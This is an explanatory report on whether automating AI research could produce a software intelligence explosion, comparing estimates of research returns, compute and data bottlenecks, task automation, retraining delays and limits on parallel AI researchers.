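Forethought's estimate of s depends on how a company uses better training. If the company only makes its existing models cheaper to run, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes them two to four times cheaper, so s is between 0.5 and 1. If it trains more capable models instead, small machine-learning experiments suggest an s of about 1.7, and studies of how people's productivity rises with their ability suggest about 2.5. With r at 1.4, s times r could range from 0.7 to 3.5. The value of s alone could therefore determine the answer, and the evidence for s is weaker than the evidence for r.

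Forethought takes s to be 2, which raises its estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8. It then raises r to about 4 to include progress in post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after the main training run, such as teaching it to reason at length or giving it tools. The estimates for image recognition and language models are too low because they mostly leave this progress out. The omission could be serious, because a single post-training innovation often helps as much on particular tasks as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold one.

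The next corrections lower r. Compute grew rapidly over the period the data cover, so hardware may have caused some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which would make sense if new hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. Forethought reduces r to 3 to account for the slower growth of experimental compute.

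Larger computers also make some old ideas more valuable. Suppose a new model design saves half of the compute in a small training run and nine tenths of it in a large one. As companies move from small runs to large ones, measured efficiency rises fivefold even though nobody has discovered anything new. Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in 2025 by retraining old designs with and without individual innovations. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9 per cent a year.

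If hardware stops growing, these automatic gains stop too, so existing estimates of r are too high for a loop that depends on software alone. However, nine per cent a year is probably too low for a leading laboratory, because its researchers could still find new designs that improve efficiency at their current scale. Forethought corrects for scale differently, by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method had found a doubling every nine months. Multiplying the estimate of r by 9/16 lowers it from 3 to 1.7.

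Finally, Forethought expects returns to worsen as software approaches its limits, and subtracts 0.5 for the progress it expects before 2030. That leaves 1.2. The upward corrections almost triple the original estimate, and the downward ones then divide it by slightly more than three, so the result is close to the original. Most of these corrections are judgements, and a moderate change to any of them could move r across the threshold. Forethought sets the limits of its range by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. It then treats every proportional change within those limits as equally likely, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates.

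### How fast AI software is improving

Every estimate of r depends on a growth rate for software quality, and the published rates differ by more than a factor of ten. The last column below shows what r would be under each rate if research effort grew at 0.86 a year, the rate of staff growth that Tadepalli uses. The periods do not match, so the column shows only how much r changes with the choice of software growth rate.

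| What researchers measured | Period | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, leaving out gains that depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training efficiency, image recognition (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.6 |
| Training efficiency, image recognition (Epoch AI) | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency, language models at GPT-2's level (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
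| Training efficiency, language models (Epoch AI) | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running efficiency, language models answering science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency, the recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use | Recent years | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |

Most of these rates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 8.4 months for language models, based on 231 models, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For image recognition, it estimates nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25. Older measurements in other fields vary even more. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that training efficiency doubled every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though both analyses were rough and covered short periods.

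Of the measures in the table, running efficiency is the closest to what the software loop requires. In a second 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated it from the fall in the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. They removed the part of the fall that came from cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). This estimate depends on a small set of models over about a year and a half. Without such a correction, prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and level. Prices also fall when companies cut their margins, or when they spend more compute on training to make a model cheaper to run.

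In the pooled figure of 0.92, Tadepalli gives half the weight to running efficiency and splits the rest equally among Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent and Epoch AI's two training estimates. Other weights could also be reasonable. Dropping the 9 per cent figure and dividing its weight between the two training estimates would raise r from 1.07 to 1.24. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Most of these measurements end before 2026, when progress in pretraining sped up.

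### Precise models and sparse data

One reader of Forethought's August report objected that its mathematics suggests more knowledge than anyone has. The report runs thousands of simulations, but some of its inputs are guesses. For example, it allows for a 3-fold to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning, and the reader asked why not 300-fold or three million-fold. The estimate of how much automation would initially speed up research is based partly on asking five researchers. The reader feared that people who see only the headline probabilities would think that evidence supports them.

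Tom Davidson, who wrote the report with Thomas Houlden, replied that the model is four lines of code and that most of the text explains how they chose the inputs. Writing the model down lets other people see each assumption, replace it and see what changes. Without the simulations, the report would still have relied on guesses, and their consequences would have been harder to see. Davidson accepted that the uncertainty about the limits of software is wider than the report's range, and removed the word "exactly" from its description of how big an explosion would be.

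Davidson's defence is more convincing for the model's structure than for its probabilities. The equations show which inputs matter, such as the value of a more capable researcher, but the probabilities depend on input ranges that someone chose rather than measured. Tadepalli warns that the share of simulations that end in an acceleration is not the probability that one will happen.

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical analysis of historical data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, the growth of compute would explain less of past progress, and existing estimates of r would need a smaller correction. A second would test algorithms in training runs of increasing size to see how often gains in small runs persist in large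 ones. A third would measure separately the contributions of better data and better algorithms, which published results combine. If most progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI systems can also filter data and create new training problems.

Few organisations can afford to run such experiments at the scale of a leading model, because testing an idea at that scale takes as much compute as training one. Chan and colleagues add that better estimates of r require knowing how companies divide research spending among people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Much of that information exists only inside the companies.

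## Could a shortage of compute, or work only people can do, stop the loop?

A software loop increases only one input to AI research, the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. The compute for experiments stays fixed, and so does the number of people available for work that AI can't do. An r above one is therefore enough for acceleration only if more automated researchers can make up for the fixed inputs.

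### Why one scarce input can cap progress

Economists call two inputs complements if each is useful only with the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Suppose each advance in AI takes researchers five days of thinking and writing code, followed by five days of running experiments. With ten times as much labour, the first part takes half a day, so an advance takes 5.5 days and progress is 1.8 times as fast. With a thousand times as much, an advance still takes almost exactly five days, because the experiments take as long as before, so adding labour can at most double the laboratory's pace.

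The constant-elasticity production function covers this case and many others. It combines research labour, L, and experimental compute, E, into total research effort, F:

F = [ε E^ρ + (1 − ε) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at one, and ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to compute at that point. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ per cent more compute per worker. The inputs are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. In the ten-day example, ε and σ are both 0.5.

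The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and experimental compute doesn't, with ε at 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for the software loop. They assume that AI can do all the research labour and that experimental compute stays fixed. In the notation used so far, their conditions for an explosion are:

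- **σ above one:** r must be above one, as before.
- **σ equal to one:** (1 − ε) × r must be above one, because only labour's share of research effort grows.
- **σ below one:** β must be negative, so that each advance makes the next one easier to find.

The last condition is very demanding. If β were negative, a fixed staff of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if experiments and labour are complements, the loop eventually fades even when AI does all the thinking.

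### What the spending of four companies suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of renting chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies bought so much more compute in response that its share of their spending rose, compute and labour are substitutes.

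On this basis σ is 2.58, well above one. But a unit of compute may not be the right measure of an experiment, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about leading models as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

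Sampling error doesn't explain the contradiction, because both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, even after allowing for guesswork in the data. The answer depends on which description of an experiment is right. Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the first description, which treats raw compute as the input. If it were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

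The second estimate also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

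*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides later evidence on that ratio, drawn from the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies. Final training runs took 12 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, compared with about 10 per cent at OpenAI in 2024. Everything else cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. That includes making synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, so it is broader than the research compute in the press report. The estimates of σ would be biased if the ratio changed over time, but not if it was wrong by a steady amount. Denain and Wu have only one period per company, so their figures can't show whether it changed.

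Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on σ inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose randomised experiments. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A correction that puts r below one

Ho and Whitfill examine the intermediate case, in which σ is one. Extra labour then always helps, but each addition helps less. They set ε to about two thirds, the compute share they inferred from OpenAI's budget. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company's budget reflects how much it believes each input contributes, and that belief may be wrong.

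With ε at two thirds, the returns to labour alone are a third of the returns to labour and compute together. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition, and from 0.96 to 0.32 when based on OpenAI's own staff and compute. Even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. If this correction is right, a software loop would almost certainly fade.

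Forethought's estimate of 1.2 includes a much smaller correction for experimental compute than Ho and Whitfill's, reducing 4 to 3 rather than to about 1.3. With Ho and Whitfill's correction, Forethought's later adjustments, which multiply by 9/16 and then subtract 0.5, would give about 0.25 instead of 1.2. The choice of correction therefore affects the result more than most of the uncertainties in measuring r.

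### Can better software make up for scarce compute?

Tom Davidson of Forethought gives the fullest reply to the argument that a shortage of compute would stop the loop. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), he calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but doubts that a shortage would stop one in its early stages.

One reply is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, so effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

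However, better software may not increase useful experiments as much as it increases AI labour. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency allows 1 per cent more AI labour but only e per cent more useful experiments. With the compute share at two thirds and σ at one, research effort rises by (1 + 2e)/3 per cent. Progress then accelerates only if e is above 0.57 when r is 1.4, or above 0.29 when r is 1.89. When r is 0.96, progress does not accelerate even if e is 1. Nobody has measured e, so Ho and Whitfill's correction is best read as the extreme case in which better software allows no extra experiments.

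A sceptic could say that AI progress depends only on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better software doesn't increase the number of these experiments, because it improves them and the largest model by the same factor. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible now than ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near zero for near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that progress could continue on fixed hardware, because the total compute available for experiments grew enormously over the same decade.

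Davidson also expects AI researchers to extrapolate from ever smaller test runs. This is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured gain in training efficiency came from changes that help more at larger scales. A small run would understate the value of such changes, and might hide it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a scenario in which algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, and Forethought accepts that it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

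The dispute over σ itself began with figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With ε at 0.5, this limits any speed-up from extra AI labour to about sixfold. Estimates across the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100. Davidson has several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck in AI research:

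- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas the loop would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- They count more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
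- A ceiling below ten seems implausibly low to Davidson, given how much abundant labour could do to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software.

Davidson concludes from these that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The first three are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better estimate. The last is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers.

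The ceilings also depend on ε, which Davidson sets at 0.5. At Ho and Whitfill's value of two thirds, the ceiling for a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to below 8, and the manufacturing ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 32 when σ is 1 but by only 10 when σ is 0.83. Davidson argues, however, that the value of σ within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

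A commenter on the post pointed out, however, that the formula assumes labour and compute are in balance today. Suppose a company had today's compute but only one slow researcher. The same calculation would show that unlimited labour could make it only a few times faster, but real laboratories with thousands of staff are far more than a few times faster than one person. Compute for experiments has also grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two are strong complements, labour may now be the scarcer one, and adding AI researchers would help more than the table suggests.

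Davidson estimates an overall chance of 10 to 40 per cent that software alone could multiply effective training compute (physical compute times algorithmic efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year. AI progress could accelerate and still fall far short of that. Davidson describes the post as quickly written and the numbers as very tentative.

### When AI can do only some of the research

So far, we have assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that compute is the scarce input. If AI can't do some tasks, people become scarce too. Jones's equation can't represent this, because it adds all researchers together. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many complementary tasks. People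 can do all of them, and AI can do a growing share.

AI then improves in capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. An AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task.

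When technology, A, rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. With human staff and physical compute fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both of these conditions:

- **Efficiency returns:** r_E = λη/β is above one.
- **Capability returns:** r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β] is above one.

Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and it is below one. Like r, both conditions compare an improvement with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

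If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, it does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, which is Baumol's cost disease again. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it takes on more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to be spread across them. Efficiency gains act like population growth because they are the only source of additional AI researchers.

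The capability condition changes the earlier conclusion about full automation. In this model, AI never takes over the last task, so human staff always set a ceiling on research. But the ceiling rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. If the tasks can't replace one another at all (σ of zero), halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, halving it raises the ceiling almost sixfold. Sustained acceleration therefore requires the human-only share to keep shrinking fast enough, but doesn't require it to reach zero.

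### How task lengths enter the calculation

The share of AI research that AI can do is hard to observe, since nobody has a complete list of the tasks. Tadepalli infers how fast the human-only share is shrinking from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It uses five inputs:

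- **Horizon growth (g_h):** the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
- **Software's part in it (s):** about 46 per cent of that growth came from better algorithms, and the rest from more training compute.
- **The spread of task lengths (k):** the longer the tasks that make up research, the more work remains after each doubling of the horizon. The estimate of 1.31 means that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.
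- **Substitution between tasks (σ):** 0.61, borrowed from a model of the wider economy because no estimate for AI research exists.
- **Growth of research labour (g_R):** 0.86 a year, from the staff numbers of leading companies.

The capability returns are then

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / [(1 − σ) × g_R] = 3.45

On these figures, software progress alone would automate 60 per cent of the remaining human work about every nine and a half months. The r of 1.07 given earlier measures the efficiency returns.

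To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37 per cent, only the capability condition fails in 7 per cent, and both fail in 7 per cent.

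The 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. About half of the draws fall on each side of the threshold because the central estimate of the efficiency returns is almost exactly at it, and a wider range of inputs would give a similar share. The inputs also describe past AI development, when compute was growing, and they cover different periods.

Efficiency is more likely than human-only work to be the constraint, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. This comparison depends less on where the threshold lies. When total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises about 2.1-fold, barely more than the twofold rise needed to keep the loop going. The same doubling of effort shrinks the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling set by human staff about elevenfold.

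The estimated capability returns would stay above one even with a fairly large error. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks, those in METR's set that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Counting all tasks over one hour would lower k to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead would lower the returns to nearly the same level. The returns would fall below one, to about 0.5, only with both changes.

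A deeper problem is that a task's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas choosing a research direction has neither. If AI still can't do some tasks because their results are hard to check, a longer time horizon would not shrink the share of work only people can do in the way the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new model structures. If AI improves only some of the algorithms a system needs, the others come to use most of the compute, and growth speeds up for a while and then stalls.

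Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, which probably makes its efficiency returns too high. Counting compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do, raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year. The efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80 if experiments get cheaper as fast as AI labour does, or to about 0.27 if they don't get cheaper at all. However, the model understates the effect of better research judgement. It would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that one task, although other forecasts expect such an AI to drive an explosion.

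### Could AI run out of data?

Training data could also run short, in quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Quantity is the least worrying of the three, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Improving data quality is harder. AI companies have done it by filtering the internet and paying experts to demonstrate their work, both of which rely on knowledge people already have. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist. This is possible in fields where checking an answer is easier than finding it, but it takes more work and compute.

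When AI invents a new technique, there is little material to train models on it. Today's models understand the transformer because they learned from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, but a technique invented last week has none of these. Since current AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something new, it could be worse at research on its own inventions than on human ones. Companies could have AI write the missing material, but that would cost money.

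Forethought argues that these costs lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so steps that would have become quicker still do, and the whole process probably takes no more than twice as long. This argument fails if each generation of AI needs disproportionately more expensive data than the last, because the extra cost would act like a higher β and reduce r. Forethought also accepts that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. To the extent that this progress came from collecting what human experts already knew, the historical values of r overstate what a loop could achieve without those experts.

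## How fast could progress become, and what would end the acceleration?

If r is above one and AI does all of the research, the size of the acceleration would depend on how fast progress is at the start, how much further software can improve, and whether training runs and teamwork can keep up.

### The first year after full automation

Forethought's August 2025 forecast, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts on the day a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour grows 900-fold at once. It assumes that the company's compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or make it safer. The forecast counts software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

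The simulation repeats a short calculation for each doubling:

1. Take the time software has recently needed to double, which Forethought puts at three months, and divide it by the initial speed-up from full automation. This gives the length of the first doubling.
2. Double the software and move the clock forward by that length.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above one and lengthens it if r is below one.
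4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its ceiling, and return to step 2.

The exponent p measures the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, so with p at 0.3 it makes progress 23 per cent faster. Forethought drew all four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
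|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57 per cent of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress in one year, and in 18 per cent it makes at least ten. Forethought rounds these figures to 60 and 20 per cent. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. A "year of progress" includes gains from growing hardware, which Forethought takes to be half of the total, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to match three years of AI progress.

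Estimates of the initial speed-up rest partly on opinion. When five AI researchers were asked directly, their answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. A simple formula gives 15. In that formula, having thirty times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think thirty times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Forethought chose 8 as its middle value to be cautious, since weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

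The headline results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that pace, three years of AI progress would fit into one. Forethought's range gives a 60 per cent chance of an initial speed-up of at least six times and a 17 per cent chance of at least 20 times, which would be enough to fit ten years into one. Both probabilities almost match the simulation's results, so the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other over a full year.

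The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. In 41 per cent of the runs, three years of progress happen in four months. At a constant pace, that would require an 18-fold speed-up, which has only a 21 per cent chance in Forethought's range. So the forecast of three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the jump at full automation, while the most extreme outcomes require r well above one. Even then, Forethought doesn't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

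### Growth can accelerate forever without a singularity

In Jones's equation with AI doing the research, any acceleration that never weakens ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. The time A needs to rise by a small amount is that amount divided by dA/dt. Adding up these times for every level from the starting point to infinity gives the date of the singularity, if the sum is finite. Ord's example of an infinite sum is

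dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A is about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as colleagues were added, in proportion to log A. Duplicated work or harder ideas could easily prevent such growth, so this example alone would make little difference.

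The length of a round of improvement makes much more difference. A successor can't contribute until an AI system has designed it and someone has trained it and put it to work. Suppose each round takes three months, and the first doubles the quality of the software, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. Software is then about a thousand times better after one year and 69 billion times better after two. That is faster than any exponential, but there is no singularity, because two years contain only eight rounds, each with a finite gain. The same holds for any fixed round length, however large the gains.

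A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the length of a round has to approach zero. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But rounds can shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity. If the first round took three months and later rounds took a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, their total length would still be infinite. If rounds shrink fast enough, even the same small gain in each one produces a singularity.

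Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Some improvements, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools, take seconds. Others, such as better pretraining, take months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and they would soon run out if the rest stayed the same.

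If rounds stop getting shorter but each still improves software by the same proportion, progress becomes exponential again, at machine speed. The acceleration would then be a transition from slow to fast exponential growth, followed by a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for "growth spurts", because the elasticities in the loop can weaken as software improves.

Although a singularity is ruled out, progress could still be very fast. If each three-month round improved software tenfold, software would improve ten-thousandfold in a year. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate fully automated software research with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and reach a singularity within six years, but their equations must have stopped applying by then. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would show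 that progress was accelerating, but no measurement over a finite period can show how far the acceleration will go.

### Training runs that take months

In the middle of Forethought's ranges, the first doubling of software takes 11 days. A three-month training run would span eight such doublings, so the resulting model would be far behind the latest research. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether this would stop the acceleration.

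A company can use some of its gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs instead of improving its models. Suppose software has to double five times before its pace of improvement doubles, which is roughly what happens when r is 2.5 and p is 0.3. The company can then use a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 per cent more software progress. The delay is larger in faster explosions. If a single software doubling otherwise doubled the pace, two would be needed once retraining is included.

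This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs as research gradually speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, the first runs would still be long. Forethought modelled that case, assuming that software progress was already about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and that half of the compute went to continuous retraining. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach its singularity.

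| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes more than ten months unless the acceleration is extreme. Long training runs therefore affect the timing, but don't by themselves turn an acceleration into a slowdown. This conclusion depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. If some steps in training have to happen in sequence and can't be sped up, Ord's minimum round length applies.

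Companies can also avoid retraining from scratch by improving a model's post-training, or by running it at lower numerical precision so that the same chips support more copies. Forethought thinks such gains could allow a very fast explosion if they were large enough. Ord's doubts about improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged apply here too, so these methods seem more useful in the months between training runs than as a replacement for those runs.

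### How many researchers can work at once?

In Jones's equation, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, however many researchers there already are. With λ at 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by ten thousand always makes progress about 250 times as fast. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

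AI research has the same problem. Many steps in an experiment depend on the results of earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. These constraints limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any moment. Better ways of dividing and coordinating work, which Trammell calls parallelization technology, can raise that limit, but developing them also takes research.

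What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- **At least as fast as effective research inputs grow.** The limit never holds research back, and the usual result for r applies.
- **More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier.** An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- **Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

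In Trammell's model, an r below one still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above one is no longer enough to predict an explosion. Past data can't show whether one would occur, because a shortage of researchers has usually limited technology more than the difficulty of using them all, and automation could reverse that.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's experiment logs. Automating research could therefore cause a large, one-time increase in the useful number of researchers. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together. Even if adding more researchers stopped helping, AI that became smarter or developed better research judgement could still speed up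 progress.

Trammell proposes measuring the missing parameter by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much research into such tools can raise that size. Fixing the time helps separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

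Several experiments from 2026 test parts of this:

- **More agents bring smaller gains.** In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34 per cent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 per cent, and 1,024 reached 55 per cent. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that.
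- **Some tasks gain nothing.** *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks. The exception was the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model.
- **Coordination can improve.** In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), AI researchers made programs for graphics chips run faster. Those that shared their findings and had specialised roles achieved running times 1.9 to 27.5 per cent shorter than those that explored independently.

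Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. The full organisation beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two models without that training, each on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, so the ability to work in parallel depends partly on training. But a single agent that could write as much text as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's main benefit was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

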